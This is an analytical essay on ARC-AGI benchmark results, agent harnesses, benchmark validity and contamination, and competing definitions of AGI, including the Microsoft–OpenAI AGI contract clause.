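Opus 5 scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's official test, while NVIDIA's coding agent AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) reached 100% using the same model. AVO keeps a lasting memory of earlier work, and a separate supervisor redirects the agent when it stops making progress. NVIDIA (2026) reports that AVO completed all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions.

A much simpler harness did almost as well. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes an open-source harness that gave Opus 5 basic tools for running commands and searching files. The model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. The harness follows the PRO-LONG design, which stores the game's history in a log and lets the agent retrieve only what it needs. In the PRO-LONG research, this design used less than a quarter of the billed tokens of two specialised harnesses, including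 Schema, that had similar scores.

Letting the model use a computer can't account for the whole difference between Opus 5's official 30% and Berman's 96%, although 凤凰网 says it does. The 30% comes from the semi-private games, while the 96% comes from the easier public ones. Sol's score in the standard harness was 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held for Opus 5, it would have scored about 51% on the public games, and Berman's set-up would have added 45 points instead of 66.

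That correction is rough, since the ratio may well be different for a stronger model, but a large effect would probably remain after any plausible correction. When ARC Prize released Opus 5's official results, The Decoder reported that six of the 25 public games had been beaten so far, while Opus 5 completed 24 in Berman's run. NVIDIA itself warns against attributing the difference between 30% and 100% to AVO, because the reasoning settings and much else differed.

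The public games had been online since March, and Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, so the model could have seen the games in training. This weakens 凤凰网's further claim that the model could not have known the answers because the rules of the games are new. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name from his agents but still warned that a model released after the games might recognise one from its appearance. If this happened, some of the credit belongs to the model's training data rather than to the harness or the model's ability to learn. This doubt applies less to the provider adapter scores, because the semi-private games are not public.

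### Notation that nobody asked for

In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra had no interpreter to run programs, but its notes came to look like code. ARC Prize reproduces one that reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. Other notes list planned changes to the game's mechanisms or match each control to its place on the screen. ARC Prize calls this an algebraic shorthand, not a full programming language, and had seen similar but less precise notes from other models.

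The symbolic part of Greenblatt's 2024 system was a Python interpreter that he attached to GPT-4o, whereas Astra supplied its own symbols. This weakens the idea that a language model can represent rules precisely only if a designer gives it a symbolic language.

The shorthand doesn't make the notes equivalent to a program search, because no interpreter checks them. ARC Prize also didn't test whether the shorthand helped, for instance by asking Astra to write its notes in ordinary sentences. Even if the notes were precise, they evidently left out something useful, since Astra did much better when the adapter preserved more of its earlier work.

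ARC Prize also used PRO-LONG to give Astra a computer, and this time the model wrote real programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and the guards' patrols. A fourth program checked its predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize regards these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no interpreter or scratch pad.

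### Why the credit doesn't divide into shares

Astra's score can't simply be split into 63 points from the model and 37 from the adapter, because the adapter would score nothing without a model and its value depends on the model inside it. The same adapter added 36 points to Astra's score at maximum effort and 80 at low effort.

The area of a rectangular field raises the same problem. Widening the field by a metre adds more area if the field is long, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the area is due to the width. One can only ask how much the area would change if the width changed and the length stayed the same. Similarly, Rodionov can say how much a verification harness adds to GPT-5.5 at a given level of effort, but nobody can say what percentage of the final score is due to the harness.

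With Opus 5, AVO scored 100% on the public games and the much simpler Strands harness scored 99.95%. Scores this close to the maximum can't show whether AVO's supervisor and elaborate memory are useful, but a harder set of games might.

### An unchanged harness on a new kind of task

A designer's knowledge of the format should stop helping when the format changes. One could freeze a harness, choose a kind of task its designers didn't know about, and run the same model on it with the frozen harness and with a minimal one. If the model succeeds with the minimal harness, the ability comes mostly from the model. If it succeeds only with the frozen harness, the designer has contributed a method that works beyond the original task. If it fails with both, the original score probably depended on knowledge of the old format, whether from the designer or from training on similar tasks.

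AVO has come closest to this test. NVIDIA first used it to speed up GPU programs. In one seven-day run, it explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 versions of a program, which ran up to 10.5% faster than a leading alternative. NVIDIA then connected the same agent to ARC-AGI-3, changing only the task-specific tools and evaluation. The agent's ability to do both is more interesting than its 100% score on ARC-AGI-3.

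Still, the people who connected AVO to the games knew the benchmark and took several ideas for the interface from VISTA, another harness for ARC-AGI-3. VISTA had already completed the same 183 levels in 7,542 actions, with Opus 5 running in Claude Code. AVO used about 12% fewer actions, but Opus 5 evidently didn't need AVO to finish the games. The transfer may therefore be stronger evidence about the model than about NVIDIA's architecture.

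Rodionov proposes repeating his comparison on AGI Maze, a set of tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. AGI Maze also has hidden environments on which he can run his agents. Repeating the comparison would show whether his harnesses help outside ARC-AGI-3, as long as he doesn't adjust them first.

### Who wrote the search code

One can also trace who wrote the code that searches, plans or checks. In Greenblatt's system, GPT-4o wrote the candidate programs and Greenblatt wrote the search around them. In Rodionov's verification harness, the agent wrote the simulation and the planner, but Rodionov required both and supplied the checking programs. In Berman's run, Opus 5 chose to use search functions and wrote them. By this standard, the designer's share of the search has shrunk a great deal in two years.

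Removing each contribution in turn and measuring how far the score falls would be a better way to assign credit than counting lines of code, because ten lines that choose between candidates can matter more than a thousand that draw the grid. Rodionov's experiment measures the effect of removing his extra requirements, but not of removing Codex, which all his agents used.

Sometimes another model writes the instructions. In a set-up by Agno, which makes software for building agents, GPT-5.6 plays the games and writes manuals for them, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then uses those manuals to play. Much of Gemini's success would be due to GPT-5.6, even though no person explained the games to either model.

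We also can't tell from authorship how the model was trained. If a company had trained its model on thousands of similar games and rewarded it for writing simulators, the files would still list the model as the simulators' author. To decide whether the model had worked out the method for itself, we would need to know what was in its training data, which the companies that sell the leading models don't publish.

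## What a benchmark score can show about generality

Even if companies published all their training data, we would still have to decide what we can infer from a score about other tasks. People care about ARC-AGI because they want to know what a system can do outside the test, and how much we can infer about that depends on how well the test represents those other tasks. Psychologists have long had the same problem, because they test for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to.

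### Four checks on a test

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews several kinds of evidence for construct validity, four of which are especially useful for a test of generality.

A test has content validity if its tasks cover every important part of the ability it is meant to measure. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 cover only part of what learning involves, because the solver gets all the examples at the start and always has to produce a finished grid. A system could score 100% on both without being able to explore or work out what the goal is, which ARC-AGI-3 requires.

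A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with an outcome outside the test. A university entrance exam has it if applicants with high scores later do well in their degrees. For a test of generality, one could check whether the systems with the highest scores are also the best at paid work that nobody prepared them for.

A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability. ARC Prize's results table gives scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 for 19 entries, mostly single models. The rankings on the two tests correlate at about 0.89, so entries that rank high on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles usually rank high on ARC-AGI-3's games. There are large exceptions, such as GPT-5.6, which scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, though the harness probably explains part of the difference.

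A test has discriminant validity if its scores don't track something it wasn't meant to measure. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that when ARC Prize tried out candidate puzzles for the benchmark on 407 people, their performance had no clear relationship with their occupation, programming skill or mathematical background. This is good evidence that the puzzles don't reward specialist knowledge in people. Oddly, performance also had no clear relationship with how good people said they were at puzzles, although people may just be poor judges of that.

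Discriminant validity is harder to establish for language models. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a test of tax law might rank the 19 entries in much the same order as the games do. The correlation of 0.89 is therefore weak evidence that the puzzles and the games both measure an ability to learn.

### What most benchmarks leave out

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow the set to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark, and the team answered 21 questions about each paper.

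| What the paper does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Picks at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or uses statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the papers defined the ability in a widely accepted way. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

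The way designers choose a benchmark's tasks affects what its scores can show. For example, people writing a mathematics exam that bans calculators pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on such an exam would not predict how it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

ARC-AGI is better than most benchmarks at defining what it measures and at testing its puzzles on people. But ARC Prize's staff and partners wrote the puzzles rather than drawing them at random from a defined population, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two testers had solved. Its results table also lists single percentages with no margin of error. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private puzzles, so the two-point gap between GPT-6.2's 95.8% and Claude Fable 5.2's 93.8% is two or three puzzles.

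### Inferences that don't combine

A high score on hidden puzzles is good evidence that a system can solve more puzzles of the same kind. Concluding that the system has general intelligence requires several further inferences, and Reynolds argues that good evidence for each step doesn't guarantee the conclusion.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle about generalizing from evidence. Every emerald examined so far is green, but each is also "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. An inference from observed cases to new ones is projectible if we have good reason to make it, and fitting the observed cases isn't reason enough. Similarly, a system with a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2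 might be able to learn any new rule, or only new rules about coloured grids, and testing it on more grid puzzles wouldn't show which.

Reynolds's main point is about chains of such inferences. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos drafted by a research tool. These figures don't show that the memos are reliable once lawyers have reviewed them. If the tool overlooks an important case in 20% of requests, and nobody asks the lawyers to look for missing cases, a fifth of the memos are seriously wrong even though both figures are true. The first figure doesn't cover the tool's search, because the model was given the relevant texts, and the second covers only invented citations.

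In a similar real-world case, companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries to two of these tools.

To catch such gaps, Reynolds compares five things wherever two studies are supposed to connect: the system, the range of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Even if all five match, the combined inference can still fail. Suppose one study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores write fewer defective drafts, and another finds that reviewers catch 90% of defective drafts. To predict the errors left after review, we would need:

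Pr(final error | score) = Σ over draft outcomes of [ Pr(final error | draft outcome, score) × Pr(draft outcome | score) ]

The second study gives only the average chance that a defective draft gets past the reviewers, not how that chance depends on the system's score. The made-up numbers below show why this matters. Each system writes 100 drafts.

| | Defective drafts | Share that reviewers catch | Errors left |
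|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring system | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Low-scoring system | 40 | 100% | 0 |
| Both | 50 | 90% | 5 |

If we applied the average catch rate of 90% to each system, we would expect one error to remain from the high-scoring system and four from the low-scoring one. But five remain from the high-scoring system and none from the low-scoring one. This could happen if the high-scoring system mostly omits important cases, which reviewers rarely notice, while the low-scoring one invents citations, which they always check.

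Reynolds concedes that existing theories of validity can already accommodate this principle. He adds a way to find the weak point in a particular argument. In the argument from ARC-AGI-2 to AGI, one weak point is the step from solving static puzzles to learning in general. ARC-AGI-3 tested part of that step directly, and the best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark launched.

An organisation with a specific job for a tool can often skip this chain of inference. A law firm, for example, can decide whether to use a tool by testing it on the firm's own requests and having its lawyers review the results. It does not need to determine whether the underlying model has general legal ability.

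### How the ARC-AGI series changed

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| What it tests or adds | Finding a rule from a few examples | Several interacting rules in one puzzle | Exploring a game and working out its goal |
| Human results | 97% and 98% for two testers | 66% of attempted test grids | At least two in ten people finished each game |
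| Best AI at or near launch | About 20% (2020) | 3% | 0.5% |
| Best AI by November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100%, or 81.2% in the standard harness |

Between 2020 and early 2024, language models grew by a factor of more than 10,000, but the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only to about 34%. It then reached 55.5% in the 2024 competition, where all the top teams used systems that adapted to each puzzle as they solved it. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% shortly afterwards.

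By then, the benchmark's designers had found several weaknesses. Together, the 2020 entries had solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by brute force. The organisers had also used the same 100 private puzzles in four competitions and given participants about 10,000 scores on them. Participants learned a little from each score about which changes to their programs helped.

The rules in ARC-AGI-2 are more complicated. In one puzzle, the solver has to cut out a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit them into matching holes. In another, rectangles with holes serve as a key, and every other shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The released version of o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting but only 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues treat the 3% as little more than noise.

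People found the new puzzles harder too, taking 2.7 minutes on average compared with about 30 seconds for the old ones. ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-2 as 100% solvable by people because at least two people solved each puzzle. A typical person may not be able to solve them all, so a system can do better than most people while scoring well below 100%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose much faster than they had on ARC-AGI-1. The best score was 3% in May 2025. By December, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026.

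ARC-AGI-3 remained difficult for an even shorter time. OpenAI's and Anthropic's next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. But Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, both without the provider adapter.

### How ARC-AGI-3 compares an AI with people

A player in ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including an undo and a click on a chosen cell. The score depends on how many of these actions the player needs. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the AI took, then:

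level score = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

Squaring increases the penalty for wasted actions, and the cap of 1.15 limits how much an unexpected shortcut on one level can raise the average. Later levels count for more because they require what the player learned earlier. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 5.

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and an AI plays like this:

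| Level | Weight | AI's actions | Level score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 6.25% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |
| **Total** | **15** | | | **4.00** |

The AI completed four of the five levels but scored only 4/15, or 27%. The total score is the average over all the games, so very different kinds of performance can produce the same total. A system would score 25% if it finished every level with twice as many actions as the baseline, or if it matched the baseline on a quarter of the games and finished no levels in the rest.

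*ARC-AGI-3* sets the baseline for each level at roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A score of 100% therefore represents a typical successful player, not a typical person. In official tests, ARC Prize stops an AI once it has taken five times the baseline number of actions on a level. This saves money and hardly affects the score, since finishing at that point would earn only 4% for the level.

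On average, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people on this measure, because it thought that even an AI that could finish the games might need much more exploration. ARC Prize now thinks that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people do once they have understood a game.

### ARC Prize 2026

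The 2026 competition set a target of 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, within limits on computing power. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* says the grand prize would go to the top score whether or not it met the target, because this was the benchmark's last year in an official competition. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, won with 91.25%, compared with a winning score of 24.03% in 2025. With 120 puzzles, Chen's score has a standard error of about 2.6 points from chance alone, so the system probably didn't pass 85% by luck. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls the award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

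Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 and won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Faisal reports that the two competitions drew 8,466 teams and that the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is supposed to test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require creating new ideas instead of applying known ones.

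### Scores that rise without the intended ability

Language models receive ARC puzzles as grids of digits, but people usually see them as colours. In 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think had written "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while working on a puzzle. Both colours matched the ones ARC uses for those digits, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. Chollet and colleagues infer that the model had seen a good deal of ARC material in training.

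Knowing the colour code isn't enough to solve a puzzle, and Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell how much this familiarity helped or whether it was deliberate. But *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could use the format to raise its score. The company could have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After the model had trained on millions of these puzzles, few of the hidden ones would be truly unfamiliar to it.

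A system can practice for a benchmark even when the test puzzles are secret. ARC-AGI-2's designers deliberately matched its evaluation sets so that average human accuracy on them differed by at most one percentage point. This makes the scores easy to compare, but it also makes the public puzzles very good practice for the private ones.

Very small models provide some of the best evidence that a high score doesn't require general ability. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, close to the 37.6% that Opus 4.5 scored in 2025. Opus 4.5 can also write software and discuss contract law, which the small model almost certainly can't.

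A harness can be just as specialised. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that one observer criticised Poetiq's harness for this. Poetiq replied that its ARC solver is specialised but the larger system behind it is for general use. Results on a very different benchmark would support this claim better than a higher ARC score would.

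There is also evidence that the progress is partly real. Chen's system ran offline on the fully private puzzles, so it can't have memorised the answers. The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 is stronger, because its designers deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. A model that had only practised the public games should have done badly on the hidden ones, but GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private set. OpenAI could have trained it on many similar games, but it would still have had to adapt to unfamiliar rules.

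Held-out tests make it very unlikely that the best systems simply remember the answers, but they don't rule out a lot of practice with the format. A system with such practice may do much worse in a format it hasn't seen.

### Mathematics and paid work

Results on other tests from late 2026 are mixed for the same generation of models. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version, compared with about 5% for the best model when the test came out in July 2025.

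The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

Comparing these results with ARC-AGI-2 gives a rough check of its criterion validity:

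| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.3% | About 21% |

Astra did best on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but only half as well as Fable 5.2 on the freelance projects. Three models are too few to show that the benchmark can't predict success at paid work, and it might still separate strong models from weak ones. But scores this close to the maximum don't help much in choosing between the leading models.

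Epoch AI also tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Despite these scores, no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any of the tasks.

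In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. A mathematics problem with a definite answer doesn't directly test for any of these weaknesses. Epoch AI's tasks come from a single research organisation, so they don't represent all paid work, but they are enough to refute the claim that a model with near-perfect scores in mathematics and on ARC-AGI can do any intellectual job to a professional standard.

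### Why failing is more informative than passing

A claim of generality covers many kinds of task, so a fair test of any one of them can refute it. If someone claims that a system can learn every game an ordinary person can learn, a single such game that it can't learn refutes the claim. Refuting a claim about most such games requires a low score on a representative sample of them.

The test also has to be fair. OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, because the model had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture. Much of the problem was that the harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning. The low score refuted the claim that Sol could play the benchmark's games well under those conditions, but not the claim that it could play them well with its earlier reasoning available.

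Passing a test supports a claim only as far as the test's items represent the full range of tasks that the claim covers. Suppose a system solves all 120 puzzles in a random sample from some population. If its true failure rate were 2.5%, the chance of this would be 0.975^120, or about 5%, so we could be fairly confident that it fails on less than 2.5% of that population. For a perfect score on 55 randomly sampled games, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 5%. But the calculation doesn't apply to tasks that could not have been in the sample, such as managing a project or writing a legal brief.

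Passing a test is evidence of generality if a narrow system would probably have failed it. Suppose a general system would pass 95% of the time and a narrow system only 5% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the tested system is general by 19. If developers have trained their models on so many similar tasks that a narrow system would pass 90% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by less than 1.1. So a high score on an unfamiliar kind of test is much better evidence of generality than the same score a year later, when developers have had time to prepare.

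## How to define AGI so that a claim can be tested

Anyone who wants to bet on AGI, or sign a contract that depends on it, needs a definition with a yes-or-no answer. Forecasters, researchers and two large companies have tried to write one. To compare their attempts, imagine a hybrid system, H, that writes and runs its own programs, scores 99% on ARC-AGI-3, and completes 40 out of 100 freelance projects at least as well as a professional would. The best systems of late 2026 have a similar profile.

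### Forecasting questions

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict a date, and defined such a system by a set of tests. The rules, which Manifold's copy of the question repeats, require a "single unified software system". In one test, the system exchanges text, images and audio with judges for two hours while they try to expose it as a machine. In another, it controls a robot to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari. It must also be highly competent in many fields.

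H has not met this definition because nobody has given it a robot to control. People who think AGI concerns only mental abilities will find this reason odd, but it is at least clear.

According to Longterm Wiki, a system needs only one successful demonstration to pass the conversation test or the car test, which favours systems that can keep trying. If H had a 5% chance of fooling the judges in each attempt, it would have a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 50. Metaculus's administrators would then have to decide whether that success came from a well-designed test.

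Metaculus also has an easier question, about "weakly general" AI. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick said in February 2026 that AI had met three of the question's four conditions: GPT-4.5 had passed a weak form of the Turing test, GPT-3 a test of working out what pronouns refer to, and GPT-4 a university entrance exam. The remaining condition involved a classic Atari video game. But each result came from a different model, so they couldn't be combined if a single system had to meet all four conditions.

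The forecasts suggest how much a single condition can matter. In October 2025, the median date was August 2027 for the weak question and October 2033 for the strong one. By mid-2026, forecasters had moved the strong date earlier, to November 2030, but the weak date slightly later, to September 2027. Perhaps they doubted that anyone would test a leading model on the old video game that the weak question includes.

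A condition can also become impossible to settle. The Turing test condition in the weak question refers to the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) ended in 2025 with the result "Ambiguous".

Some people worry that a system could pass every test in the strong question without being general. Traders in a tiny play-money market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance of this at 76%. The market's creator will settle it based on whether they feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI, but the tests were supposed to replace that kind of personal judgement.

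Barnett later wrote a question that relies on conversation alone, with judges and human participants who are experts on how AI systems fail. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants, or one person out of five. This test is precise, but H's puzzle score and freelance work would not count.

### Tests based on work

A simpler proposal is that an AI is AGI if it can replace people in more than half of today's jobs. The usual objection is that no person can do half of all jobs, so passing the test would require far more than human-level intelligence.

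One reply is that many people could pass if they had about three weeks to learn each job, because a lot of jobs, such as cashier or assembly-line worker, are quick to learn. This depends on whether "half of all jobs" is measured by workers or by occupations. An adaptable person might manage the jobs that half of all workers hold, but probably not half of the occupations on an official list.

The objection is good if AGI means the kind of generality that individual people have. It matters much less to a government that wants to know how many workers an AI could replace.

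Andrew Ng's *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposes a test in which a judge designs several days of work on a computer and doesn't reveal it in advance. This avoids having to list all the jobs. For example, the judge might train the AI to work in a call centre and then have it take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI has internet access and ordinary software, as a remote worker would, and passes if it does the work as well as a skilled professional.

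Ng wants the work kept secret so that developers can't tune their models to it. He also thinks a fixed set of tasks measures only a small part of intelligence, whereas a judge can probe wherever they like. He wants to reduce the hype around AGI and says it would be good if every system failed the test.

But the proposal doesn't specify how many judges to use or how to combine their verdicts. Suppose H could do 40% of the jobs that judges might choose. With one judge, it would have a 40% chance of passing. With three judges who chose independently, it would have a 78% chance of satisfying at least one, but only a 6% chance of satisfying all three. A company that could choose the judge could easily arrange a pass.

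### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, their contract gave Microsoft rights only to technology developed before AGI. The contract became public during a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), its definition of AGI was almost the same as the one in OpenAI's charter, but it referred to "a highly autonomous system" where the charter has "systems". The contract therefore seems to rule out a collection of hybrids that each do one job, which the charter might count as AGI.

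*OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* reports that a clause let OpenAI's board cut off Microsoft's access by deciding that AGI had arrived. The board therefore had to apply a vague definition, and a great deal of its own company's money depended on the decision. The Wall Street Journal's sources, quoted by Futurism, said that some Microsoft executives thought the clause was "arbitrary and unenforceable". The same sources said that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Such an agent could be narrower than H.

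In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a condition for AGI that was easier to measure. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report that AGI would require systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the condition about outperforming people at work.

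Nobody can directly observe whether a system is able to earn money it has not yet earned, even though the profit figure looks objective. Earning the money wouldn't show that H was general either, since all of it might come from the 40% of projects that H does well.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 at the latest. But its rights to models and products would run until 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, so a finding of AGI now mattered less.

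A panel makes the judgment more independent, but its members still need a standard to judge by. The Decoder complained that the companies hadn't published a clear definition of AGI, the panel's criteria or the names of its members.

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. Two months later, they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft used the same words). Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. The companies didn't explain why they replaced a condition that could be disputed for years with dates that are easy to check.

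### Five criteria for a definition

A June 2026 paper, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, rates definitions of AGI by how well they would let independent people reach a public verdict. It uses five criteria:

- **Testability:** competent people could agree on whether a system had passed.
- **Generality:** the system must do well across a range of fields fixed in advance, or on tasks it wasn't prepared for.
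- **Autonomy:** the definition states whether the system has to act on its own initiative. Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- **Comparison:** the definition specifies the standard, such as which people the system has to match.
- **Stability:** nobody can change the threshold after seeing the results, and old results still make sense after a revision.

| Definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
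|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Better than people at many tasks" | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Morris and colleagues | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The first row is a composite of popular claims. The view that AGI has no shared definition sets no threshold, so it gets a low score for testability and no other scores. OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous" systems but gives no way to check autonomy, so it scores only "partial" on that criterion. If a client had to answer H's questions twice a day, we couldn't tell from the charter whether H was autonomous enough.

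The high score for Chollet's definition is debatable because it is based on the ARC-AGI benchmarks and not on his formula, which nobody can calculate. H scores almost perfectly on the part that is easy to test, but we still don't know whether it meets the definition.

The paper then audits each definition on who wrote it, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, whether anyone can check or appeal, and who may change the rules. It finds that OpenAI's charter names no certifier and leaves revisions to the company. Hendrycks and colleagues certify systems with their own tests, and ARC Prize runs an open competition but keeps control of the tasks. The paper doesn't treat a financial interest as proof that a definition is wrong. That seems right, because a company can write a good definition and still be a poor choice of judge.

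Some claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to use the same comparison but require AI to match the adult in all ten abilities they test, so a system with no long-term memory can meet the first definition and fail the second.

According to the paper, one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so we don't know whether other people would give the same scores. The criteria also include little about how many attempts a system gets or how much it can spend, and both matter a great deal for hybrids.

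### What to fix in advance

A claim about H needs seven things settled before the test. If any is left open, H's supporters and critics can both say the result supports them.

The first step is to define what counts as the system, because everything else depends on it. H's 99% comes from a language model in a harness that gives it a computer. Suppose the model alone scores 70%. A supporter can then quote 99% as H's score, and a critic can quote 70%. If the developer used one harness for the games and another for the freelance projects, a critic can also argue that H is two narrow systems. Todd makes the good point that if a model would be AGI only with scaffolding that nobody has built, we don't have AGI yet. The system should therefore be whatever the developer hands over on a given date. The rules also need to cover whether it may hire people online or consult another model.

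The choice of task population can reverse a verdict even when everyone agrees on what H can do. If two of a country's ten occupations employ 60% of its workers, and H can do only those two, then it can do most jobs counted by workers but only a fifth of occupations. H's score also depends on which projects the organisers sample. Its 40% could be too high if they choose only projects that end in an easily graded file, because those leave out meetings and negotiations. It could be too low if the projects are unusually difficult.

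How capable H looks also depends on which humans it is compared with. It matched specialists on 40 projects, while an ordinary adult might match them on five. A supporter can call H far more capable than an ordinary adult, and a critic can point to the 60 projects on which a specialist did better. The rules should also cover whether the specialists can use AI. If they can, the standard will rise with every new model, and H could stop qualifying as AGI even if its own performance stays the same.

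A testable definition also needs limits on time, cost and human help. Suppose H succeeds on 40 projects with one attempt at each, but on 55 if it makes five attempts and the client picks the best. The supporter will quote 55, and the critic will say that the client did part of the work. If H spends $3,000 on computing to finish a $200 job, the supporter can say that H can do the job, and the critic can say that nobody would hire it.

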